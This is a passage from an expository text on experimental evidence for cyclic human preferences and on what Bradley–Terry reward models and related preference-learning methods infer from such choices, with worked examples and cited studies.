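| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | Triangle inequality | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Triangle inequality | 3 |
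| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |

A significance test and a Bayes factor disagree about Participant 1. This person's percentages violate the triangle inequality for six sets of three lotteries, but never by more than 0.15. According to the significance test, a mixture of rankings could plausibly have produced the choices (p = 0.34). The Bayes factor compares the average probability of the choices across all percentages that the triangle inequality allows with their average probability across all possible percentages. The choices are about ten times as probable under the second, unrestricted model.

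For participants 2, 4 and 5, the Bayes factors count strongly against weak stochastic transitivity but not against the triangle inequality. Like the reader, they have majority cycles that a mixture of transitive rankings could explain. Participants 1, 3 and 6 provide the evidence for cycles that no such mixture can explain.

### Repeating the experiment

Tversky had selected his eight participants from a group of eighteen because their preferences seemed to cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that if none of the other ten would have violated the triangle inequality, the one clear violation could be a false alarm.

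They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose 20 times between every pair of Tversky's lotteries, with the prizes raised to their equivalent in 2007 dollars. They did the same for five lotteries with equal average payouts and five with non-cash prizes, such as about 40 film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both cash sets, and nobody did in the non-cash set. Thirty-six of the 54 data sets had no violations at all.

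The test was sensitive enough to find most violations in a simulation. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated choices from 1,000 random sets of percentages that violated the triangle inequality, and the test detected the violation in 77% of the sets. Violations close to the limit would be harder to detect.

Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's data with those of four replications, including this one. The five studies had 116 participants, but no choices were available for the 26 whom Tversky and another experimenter, Montgomery, had screened out. Ranyard and colleagues fitted the gradual and threshold models from the previous section to the choices of each of the other 90, and compared them with models that rule out cycles.

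The best-fitting model implied majority cycles for 34 of the 116 people (29%), and Bayes factors implied them for 41 (35%). Violations of the triangle inequality were less common, at 18 people (16%) by the best-fitting model and 27 (23%) by Bayes factors. These shares assume that no one who was screened out had cycles, so they are probably slightly too low. The table gives the Bayes factor results for the three studies that avoid this problem by testing all their participants.

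| Study | People | Majority cycles | Violations of the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 77 | 31 (40%) | 20 (26%) |

The tendency to cycle also seems to be fairly stable within a person. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would contain majority cycles. They predicted cycles for 29 people, and the best-fitting model implied them for 19 of these, but for only 4 of the 31 others they could check. Random errors would not produce such a difference, although a stable habit of switching between rankings could.

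The number of people classified as intransitive depends on the models that researchers compare. In a search for brain activity linked to intransitive choices, Kalenscher and colleagues used their own index to classify 18 of their 30 participants as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the same choices with Bayes factors. They assigned seven people to models that allow intransitive preferences and 14 to transitive models, and left nine unclassified.

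Ranyard and colleagues' count of 16 for the same people is higher partly because the two papers define transitivity differently. Brown and colleagues treated a person as transitive if either weak stochastic transitivity or a mixture of rankings best explained their choices. Five of the 16 have majority cycles but satisfy the triangle inequality, so a mixture of rankings could explain their choices. The gradual model, which Brown and colleagues did not include, may account for much of the remaining difference. It has only two parameters and makes sharper predictions than their models, so the same amount of data can strongly support it.

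### Birnbaum's objection to percentages

Birnbaum objects to both conditions because they ignore which combinations of answers a person gives. The table illustrates this with two people who both choose A over B 65% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 55% of the time.

| Answers in one pass through the three pairs | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 45% | 0% |
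| Ranking B, C, A | 35% | 0% |
| Ranking C, A, B | 20% | 0% |
| Ranking B, A, C | 0% | 25% |
| Ranking A, C, B | 0% | 10% |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0% | 55% |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0% | 10% |

The first person is the reader, if she keeps one criterion throughout each pass. The second gives cyclic answers in 65% of passes. A test that uses only the percentages cannot distinguish the two. Tversky's surviving records do not show which answers his participants gave in the same pass, so nobody can now tell which of these people they resembled.

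Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a mixture of intransitive preferences that fits the same data. In an earlier paper, they considered analysing whole patterns of answers but concluded that this would require larger experiments than anyone had yet run.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a block of questions but that she sometimes gives answers that don't match them. Each block includes every question twice. If she errs on a question with probability e, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she truly prefers. If they differ 18% of the time, for example, her error rate is 10%.

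If she truly prefers A to B in a fraction p of the blocks, she chooses A both times with probability

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

The first term covers blocks in which she prefers A and makes no error, and the second covers blocks in which she prefers B and errs twice. Similar formulas give the probability of each pattern of answers to all three questions. A researcher can fit these formulas to the observed patterns to estimate how often each of the six rankings and two cycles is the person's true preference. Researchers can also apply the method to a group of people who each answer every question twice.

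The two sides also disagree about independence. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that every choice is independent of the others and that the probabilities stay the same throughout the experiment. Birnbaum checked these assumptions against Regenwetter and colleagues' data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, two passes through the questions tended to be less alike the further apart they were. If the assumptions held, the gap between passes would not affect how alike they were. The participants' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment, which casts doubt on the test's significance levels.

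Choice percentages can hide an intransitive pattern. In 12 of 20 passes, one student chose the higher prize in all three neighbouring pairs among four of the lotteries, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first and last. Someone who drew a new transitive ranking for each choice would do this in at most 32% of passes, so the probability of 12 or more such passes would be at most 0.008. The triangle inequality test had given p = 0.09 for this student. Birnbaum notes that there are five ways to pick four lotteries out of five, so the result could still be a coincidence.

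Despite these objections, Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is little evidence for the cycles Tversky reported. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested lotteries similar to Tversky's and, using the true-and-error method, estimated that only 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences over three of the lotteries. Most participants seemed to have one stable ranking and to make occasional errors.

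Researchers using the same method have found many more cycles among other lotteries. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of three lotteries to produce cycles in people who choose whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. In one set, X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9.

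One hundred people answered every question twice. In between, they ranked the three lotteries in each set from best to worst, which forced them to order the lotteries consistently. Birnbaum (2020) reports in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that 26 of them still gave the same cycle both times for the set above. This cycle was the reverse of the predicted one, which nobody gave twice.

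Birnbaum estimated that 51% of participants truly had this reverse cycle, though the model fitted the answers for that set poorly. The model fitted two other sets better, and the estimates for those were 34% and 38%. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%. These results are good evidence that some people have cyclic preferences, but not that they choose the lottery most likely to pay more.

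### Choices that are not gambles

Tversky ran a second experiment in which 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He selected 15 who seemed to ignore small differences in intellectual ability, estimated how large a difference each of them ignored, and gave them new applicants spaced to match those estimates. In the new choices, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced cycles. Tversky calculated that noisy but transitive preferences would have produced 20%, and that ignoring small differences would have produced 30%. He could not test each student separately because he had only three answers per pair.

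Schmidt and Stolpe tested whether people follow a majority of criteria when they compare states of health. They described these states to 98 economics students:

| State | Chance of immediate death | Further years of life | Days of migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B is better than A on two criteria, C is better than B on two, and A is better than C on two. Only six students gave cyclic answers, and only one of those gave the cycle that choosing by a majority of criteria would produce. In a second set of states, eight students gave cyclic answers, two of them in the predicted direction. Schmidt and Stolpe had adjusted the states so that errors would produce both cycles about equally often, and neither cycle was significantly more common.

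This rate is much lower than the one May found with the same kind of profile. One possible reason is that May described the partners in words such as "intelligent" and "good looking", whereas the health states came with numbers. A 33% chance of death is hard to treat as just one criterion against two when the alternative is five fewer years of life and one more day of migraine a week, so students may have weighed the sizes of the differences instead of counting criteria.

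Cycles also seem to be uncommon when people judge their own reasons for doing something. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021) asked 250 university students to compare reasons for studying, such as interest in the subject, getting a diploma and meeting friends. Each student's answers covered 27 sets of three reasons, and 5% of all the sets were cyclic. About 62% of the students had no cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every set had an independent 5% chance of being cyclic. The cycles were therefore concentrated in a minority of students, although some concentration is inevitable because the sets overlap.

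*Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* (Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues, 2022) found cycles in 8% of 2,223 sets, and 32% of the 247 participants had at least one. Participants also compared themselves, their mother and their best friend by age, height and weight. These quantities have a true order, so any cycle must come from a mistake or from not knowing the facts. The rate of cycles in these comparisons was 2.6% on average and 4% for weight.

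People may make more mistakes about their motives than about their mother's age, so the gap between 8% and 2.6% does not show that the remaining 5.4% were genuine cycles. Participants were also asked to sort the statements by type of motivation. The 38% who put at least one statement under a type other than the one the questionnaire intended were more likely to give cyclic or tied answers.

Yu and colleagues had 43 people, 23 of whom had frontal lobe damage, choose 15 times between every pair of five artworks, five brands of chocolate bar and five lotteries. Only six of the 129 tests showed a significant violation of the triangle inequality, about as many as chance would produce. However, five of the six involved lotteries and the other involved chocolate.

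The study also shows why counting cycles can mislead. When each person answered a separate set of questions once, participants with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area involved in valuing options, gave cyclic answers in 9.9% of sets, compared with 5.7% for healthy participants. But none of the participants with this damage significantly violated the triangle inequality in their repeated choices. Yu and colleagues concluded that these participants' preferences were more variable but still transitive.

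### How common and how strong the cycles are

The evidence suggests that cycles are uncommon in most comparisons but can affect a substantial minority of people when an experimenter designs the options to produce them. Even small changes to the design can affect the results. In Tversky's original list of lotteries, 13 of 36 students switched from choosing by prize to choosing by chance of winning. Only 6 did so when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he made the steps in the prize smaller.

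The cycles are also usually weak. We can measure a cycle's strength by its least consistent preference. Even in the strongest cycle for each of Tversky's six participants with majority cycles, that preference appeared in only 60% to 70% of choices, so these selected people often chose against their own cycle. Butler and Pogrebna's experiment gives better evidence of strong cycles, because 26 people gave the same cycle twice, but two passes are too few to show how consistently any one of them would repeat it.

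None of these figures estimates how often people have cyclic preferences among everyday options. Most of the participants were students, and the experiments with the highest rates used options researchers had chosen because a theory predicted they would produce cycles. Forced choices may also inflate the rates. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries, or has no preference, must still pick one, and that when people pick each lottery about half the time, majority cycles easily arise by chance.

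*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) recommends reporting the proportion of intransitive sets of three whenever researchers derive a ranking from pairwise choices. For judgements of AI answers, researchers would need to compare this proportion with how often the same annotators change their minds. If annotators had stable rankings but erred in 20% of comparisons, 16% of their sets of three would be cyclic, so a finding of 15% would not be evidence of cyclic preferences.

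## What a single-utility learner infers from cyclic choices

A Bradley–Terry fit gives every option a utility even when the choices form a cycle. The reader with three drafts chooses A over B 65% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 55% of the time. No three utilities reproduce these percentages, so the training algorithm finds the utilities that make her choices most probable. An AI system trained on her choices would then aim for the draft with the highest utility.

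### What the fitted utilities match

Suppose the reader compares each pair of drafts equally often, and so many times that chance variation disappears. Let p(A,B) be the share of comparisons in which she chooses A over B, and q(A,B) the share that the model predicts. If the algorithm raises A's utility slightly, the log-probability of her choices changes in proportion to

[p(A,B) − q(A,B)] + [p(A,C) − q(A,C)]

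Each bracket is positive if she chooses A more often than the model predicts. At the best fit, no small change to the utilities improves the fit, so the brackets must sum to zero. A's total predicted wins therefore equal its total observed wins, and the same is true for B and C. Only one set of utilities achieves this, apart from adding a constant to all of them.

| Draft | Wins over its two rivals | Borda score | Fitted utility |
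|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |

B comes first, narrowly ahead of A. The model gets the totals right but every single comparison wrong:

| Comparison | Her choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 80% | 63% |
| C over A | 55% | 38% |

All three predictions are 17 percentage points too low. With three options, the errors must be equal. If the model underestimates A's chance against B, it must overestimate A's chance against C by the same amount to get A's total right, and the same reasoning applies to B and C.

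The model predicts that she will choose B over A 52% of the time, although she chooses A 65% of the time. It also predicts that she will usually choose A over C, but she usually chooses C. Any ranking must contradict at least one of her three majority choices. The fitted utilities contradict two, although the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one.

### Hidden context and the Borda theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this connection with Borda scores holds whenever all pairs are equally common in the data and the utility function can take any value for each option. Under those conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a higher utility than B exactly when A has the higher Borda score.

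The proof uses only the fact that each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Suppose A had a higher Borda score than B but its fitted utility were no higher. Then A's predicted chance of beating any third option would be no higher than B's, and its predicted chance of beating B would be at most a half. A's predicted wins would therefore add up to no more than B's, which contradicts A having more observed wins. The theorem still holds if the algorithm penalises large utilities, as many do to keep them finite.

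Siththaranjan and colleagues use the theorem to study hidden context, meaning any information that affects a person's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. They write the utility of an option a as u(a, z), where z is a context that varies from one comparison to the next. The context could be who is answering, what day it is, a random error in judgement, or the objective the person is judging by.

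The criterion the reader uses when she judges fits this definition. It determines which draft she picks, but the training data contain only the two drafts and her choice. Here z is accuracy with probability 0.45, kindness with probability 0.35 and brevity with probability 0.20.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda score is its average rank among the options across contexts. For the reader, a draft gets 1 point for coming first on a criterion, half a point for second and nothing for third, and each criterion is weighted by how often she uses it. Draft A comes first for accuracy, last for kindness and second for brevity, so its score is 0.45 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.55. The learner has in effect found a weighted sum of her criteria, but the sum uses only the drafts' ranks on each criterion, and the weights are how often she uses each one.

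The matching of wins holds however the percentages arose. It applies to people whose cycles come from ignoring small differences or from regret, even when no mixture of transitive rankings could explain their choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of such mixing in an experiment with language models. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains some comparisons of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite objective, so that a reward model could not guess the objective from the prompt. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

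| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did slightly worse on helpfulness but still scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. The two objectives came from labelling instructions rather than one person's shifting attention, but a reward model receives the same kind of data either way.

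### How the choice of questions changes the ranking

The Borda theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what happens when they are not. For each pair, the gap between the true and predicted chances is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average of these gaps, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. A model that cannot fit every pair will therefore fit the common ones best.

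The table shows the utilities that result from the reader's percentages when an engineer changes only the mix of questions. C's utility is set at 0 throughout.

| Questions | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0 | B, A, C |
| A and B ten times as often as the other pairs | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0 | A, B, C |
| No questions about A and C | 2.01 | 1.39 | 0 | A, B, C |
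| No questions about A and B | −0.20 | 1.39 | 0 | B, C, A |
| No questions about B and C | −0.20 | −0.82 | 0 | C, A, B |

Any of the three drafts can rank first. A overtakes B if the engineer asks about those two more than 7/6 as often as about each of the other pairs, so even a slight imbalance can change the ranking. In the last three rows, the model fits the remaining percentages perfectly because two comparisons among three drafts cannot form a cycle, so an engineer who checked the fit would see no sign of a problem.

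If a single utility function explained her choices, the mix of questions would not affect the fitted utilities, given enough data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit then recovers the true percentages for every pair that appears. An engineer could test whether one function is enough by fitting the model to two different mixes of the same pairs and checking whether the utilities change by more than chance would explain.

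The test would be uninformative for some datasets. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry model can always represent the data if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources. Engineers sometimes create such data by taking the winners from a "good" generator and the losers from a "bad" one. The model would then fit perfectly because of how they built the dataset, however anyone's preferences are structured.

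Adding options can also reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth draft, D, which is a copy of A made slightly worse in every respect. Each criterion ranks D immediately below A, so the reader always chooses A over D, and she treats D like A in every other comparison. With all six pairs equally common, the Borda scores become:

| Draft | Before adding D | After adding D |
|---|---|---|
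| A | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.43 |
| D | – | 0.37 |

A moves from just behind B to well ahead of it, because A wins every comparison with D, its inferior copy, while B wins only 35% of its comparisons with D. Nobody would choose D when A is available, and her criteria still rank A, B and C as before. Inferior copies of C would help C in the same way, and three would be enough to put it first.

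The learner therefore violates Independence, as Borda counting does. Asking some questions more often also changes the ranking while the whole profile stays the same. This goes further than violating Independence, because Arrow's rules take only a profile as input.

### Splitting choices into scores and cycles

A researcher can measure how much of the data a single utility function could express, instead of forcing all of it into one. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses a Hodge decomposition to split pairwise data into a part made of differences between scores and a part made of cycles. The voters who supply the comparisons can be people or one person's criteria.

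The method can start from win margins. The reader chooses A over B 65% of the time and B over A 35%, so A's margin over B is 0.30. B's margin over C is 0.60, and C's over A is 0.10. If these margins were differences between scores, they would add up to zero around the loop, because the loop starts and ends at A's score. They add up to 1.00. With three options, the cyclic part of each margin is a third of this total, and the rest is a difference between scores.

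| Comparison | Margin | Cyclic part | Score part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.30 | 0.333 | −0.033 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| C over A | 0.10 | 0.333 | −0.233 |

The score part puts B 0.033 above A and 0.267 above C. These gaps are 4/3 as large as those between the Borda scores. Jiang and colleagues show that the method always gives the Borda ranking when every pair is equally common. When some pairs are more common than others, the method becomes a weighted least-squares fit, and its result again depends on the mix of questions.

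The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total. The squared margins total 0.46, of which the cyclic part accounts for 0.333, or about 72%. The scores a learner would optimise account for only 28% of the pattern in her choices. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking needs a "certificate of reliability" of this kind, and that when the cyclic part is large, there is no reason to consider the scores more informative than the cycles.

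A Bradley–Terry fit is close to the score part of this split but does not equal it. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing an option and the chance of rejecting it. On that scale, about 69% of the reader's pattern is cyclic, and the score part gives A, B and C utilities of 0.53, 0.65 and 0, while the fitted utilities were 0.48, 0.55 and 0. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that, for win-or-lose data, the curved logistic function mixes some of the cyclic structure into the fitted utilities. Comparing every pair equally often does not fully prevent this.

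Chance variation also produces cycles, and more of them as the number of options grows. If someone tossed a coin for every choice, the cyclic share of the squared margins would average one third with three options and 80% with ten. With more data, these margins would shrink towards zero, whereas those in a genuine cycle would not. A researcher therefore has to compare the size of the cyclic part with the size that chance would produce.

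A low cyclic share can also mislead. Suppose we add a page of gibberish, which loses every comparison, to the reader's three drafts. The cyclic share falls from 72% to 11% because the scores fit her rejections of the gibberish very well, but her conflict over A, B and C is unchanged. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar situation with food. People may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still agree that the second group is better than the first. A learner can use such a ranking to avoid bad options, but training a language model to maximise the score pushes it towards the top of the ranking, where small differences decide the result.

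When some pairs are missing from the data, cycles can also be longer than three. For example, if six options are arranged in a ring, a person might compare only neighbours and prefer each option to the next. No three options have all been compared with one another, so a search for cyclic triples would find nothing. The decomposition assigns such loops to a separate "harmonic" part.

### When no reward model can match the majority choices

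Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with another way of fitting a reward would not remove the problem of cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider a much weaker requirement, that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two responses wins more than half of the comparisons, by any margin. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority choices contain no cycle.

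This follows from the earlier theorem on when a utility function exists, because majority choices without ties or cycles form a complete and transitive ranking. Researchers with data on every pair need to check only sets of three for cycles. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. Either C beats A, which makes a cycle of three, or A beats C, which makes a shorter cycle without B. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

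The reader's majority choices are cyclic, so no reward model can match them. But a Bradley–Terry fit can fail even when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. X is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, Y is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, and Z is always worth 2. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. Majority choices and average values both rank the options X, Y, Z. Yet Y's Borda score is 0.65 and X's is 0.60, so the fitted model ranks Y first.

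How often majority choices are cyclic depends on how people rank the responses. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six rankings of three responses and found cycles in about 6%. They also proved that, with at least three people, the probability of at least one cycle among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version of the theorem, each person's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random from all possible rankings.

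Liu and colleagues assume that every individual has a transitive ranking, and remark that cyclic individuals would be impossible to align with even one at a time. But their proof needs only a list of rankings, so it carries over to one person if each of her criteria supplies a ranking. It then assumes that:

- she has at least three criteria, each of which ranks all the responses without ties;
- the rankings are independent of one another and all equally likely;
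- an option wins a comparison when most of the criteria favour it.

The reader meets the last assumption even though she uses her criteria unequally often. She uses none of them more than half the time, so any two together outweigh the third. If she used accuracy more than half the time, her majority choices would always follow accuracy and could never form a cycle.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, then under these assumptions, with three criteria, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, independently of the others. With 30 responses, or ten groups, the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 150 responses, it is at least 94%. The true chances are higher because these figures ignore triples that mix responses from different groups.

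The second assumption is the least realistic. Liu and colleagues relax it by letting some responses tend to rank higher than others for everyone, within fixed limits. When the rankings come from one person's criteria instead of from different people, this means some drafts can tend to do well on every criterion. The rankings must still be independent apart from that shared tendency, but real criteria are often correlated, positively or negatively. Accuracy and brevity, for example, conflict when a more accurate draft needs more words. In Gordienko and colleagues' data, the rankings that AI models received from real metrics were transitive far more often than random rankings. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that someone with several independent criteria has some cycle among hundreds of possible responses, but it does not show how likely this is for an actual person.

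A cycle among mediocre responses would matter little if one response beat all the others. Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the chance that such a response exists also falls towards zero, though much more slowly. With three people, or three criteria, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

### Whether a cycle is a preference or a mistake

A learner could try to keep a single utility by treating part of the cycle as error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the learner cannot determine which part from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function, which captures what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work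 out both.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that turns it into exactly what the person does. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Observing her in more situations does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever an AI system then does on her behalf, it could fall short of the best course by at least half the largest possible shortfall, because some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that result.

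Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that this does not help either. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and behaves as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds perfectly.
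- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and fails every time.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, with both the reward function and the planner reversed. Strictly, these results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation.

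The true-and-error model from the previous section contains a small example of the reversal. If a person prefers A to B with probability p and errs with probability e, she chooses A twice with probability p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e². This probability stays the same if we replace p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e. Someone who usually prefers A and rarely errs therefore gives the same answers as someone who usually prefers B and nearly always errs. Researchers exclude the second person by assuming that error rates are below one half.

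The assumption that a person chooses the option she prefers more than half the time is enough to identify a ranking when her majority choices are transitive. When they form a cycle, the assumption conflicts with the idea that she has one ranking, because whichever ranking we give the reader, she must choose against it more than half the time in at least one comparison. If her true ranking is A, B, C, she chooses wrongly between A and C 55% of the time. If it is B, C, A, she is wrong about A and B 65% of the time, and if it is C, A, B, she is wrong about B and C 80% of the time. She might instead be making no errors and switching between criteria.

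A learner that insists on one ranking therefore needs a more specific assumption about her errors, and that assumption determines which draft wins:

| Assumption about her errors | Ranking that fits best |
|---|---|
| More likely when utilities are close, as in the Bradley–Terry model | B, A, C |
| Equally likely in every comparison | A, B, C |
| As in the Bradley–Terry model, but she tends to pick the draft she likes less | C, A, B |

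The second row uses Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of her individual choices. That ranking contradicts 37% of them, compared with 47% for the Bradley–Terry ranking. The equal-error model makes her choices slightly more probable than the Bradley–Terry model does, so the fit gives no reason to prefer B. The third row fits exactly as well as the first, and we reject it only because we assume that people mostly choose what they like.

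### How good a compromise it is

Defenders of the single utility can accept all this and still argue that a conflicted person needs a compromise. No choice could satisfy all three of the reader's majority preferences. The Borda ranking uses every comparison. It never ranks a draft above one that is better on every criterion, since the better draft must win more often against every rival. It also partly reflects her conflict, because the fitted utilities of A and B are almost equal.

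Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility across contexts if the context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover average utilities from comparisons. Suppose X is always worth 0, while Y is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. The person picks each of them half the time. She would do the same if Y were worth 1 or −3, although its average value would then be −1 instead of 1. Because the choices are the same in both cases, no model, Bradley–Terry or otherwise, can determine from them which option has the higher average utility.

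But the reader's scores do not vary randomly and independently, because when she judges by kindness, B and C go up together and A goes down. Weighting her scores from the earlier example by how often she uses each criterion gives A 6.30, B 6.25 and C 4.80. A comes narrowly first, whereas the Borda scores put B first, because they count places and ignore how far apart the drafts are.

Ignoring distances can be harmful when an option is excellent in one context and terrible in another. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own value, while the rest were worth either twice their value or nothing, with equal probability. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda scores. Option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda score is 0.5, the same as option 0.4's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that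 giving less weight to extreme values can be good or bad. It limits the influence of an intense but mistaken judgement, but it also plays down a serious harm that the person notices only occasionally.

The weights are hard to defend as a summary of what the reader values. Accuracy gets 0.45 because she judges by it 45% of the time, but she may do so more because errors are easy to spot than because they matter to her. Tversky expected the way options are presented to affect how people compare them, so a redesigned annotation form could change the weights without changing her values.

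Training can also make the model give one of two nearly tied options far more often than the other. B's fitted utility is only 0.068 higher than A's. If τ is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the earlier model, full training multiplies the model's odds of giving B instead of A by e^(0.068/τ), which is about 4 when τ = 0.05 and about 900 when τ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues note that the penalty is typically small. The reader could therefore receive B almost every time, although she would choose A over B in 65% of direct comparisons.

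The compromise is most reasonable when someone has chosen the options and the mix of questions for good reasons, and when how often the person uses a criterion fairly reflects its importance. These are decisions about how to settle her conflict, but in ordinary preference learning they usually depend on which responses and pairs happen to be in the dataset.

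## Learning methods that drop the single utility

Some learning methods replace the single utility with several, or give each option a range of utilities. Others use no utilities and learn only how options compare in pairs. A method with several utilities suits someone like the reader with three drafts, who follows different consistent rankings at different times. A pairwise model can also represent someone whose preferences form a cycle.

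### A range of scores for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The input is the usual set of pairwise choices, but the output for each option is a probability distribution over utilities. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve, and a language model predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the text. The probability of choosing A over B is then

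P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. In the categorical version, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced utilities. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as with an ordinary reward model. The spread stands for conflict in the answers, not for a shortage of data, so it can persist however large the dataset is.

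Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context with r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between options. The rest comes from the spread within each option. They calculated r² for the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described in the previous section. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions, but a single figure is hard to interpret, since 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other.

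They repeated the test with pairs of safe and harmful responses. A designer can score each response by its average utility or, more cautiously, by the utility it has only a 1% chance of falling below.

| Model trained on both objectives | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average utility | 30.5% | 68.4% |
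| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average utility | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning distributions did not help by itself. When responses were scored by the averages of their distributions, both versions favoured the harmful response more often than the ordinary reward model did. The improvement came from scoring cautiously, which is the designer's decision about how to treat conflict, not something the algorithm learned from the choices. A similar rule would give the reader draft A, because its lowest score on any criterion is 3, while B and C each have a 2.

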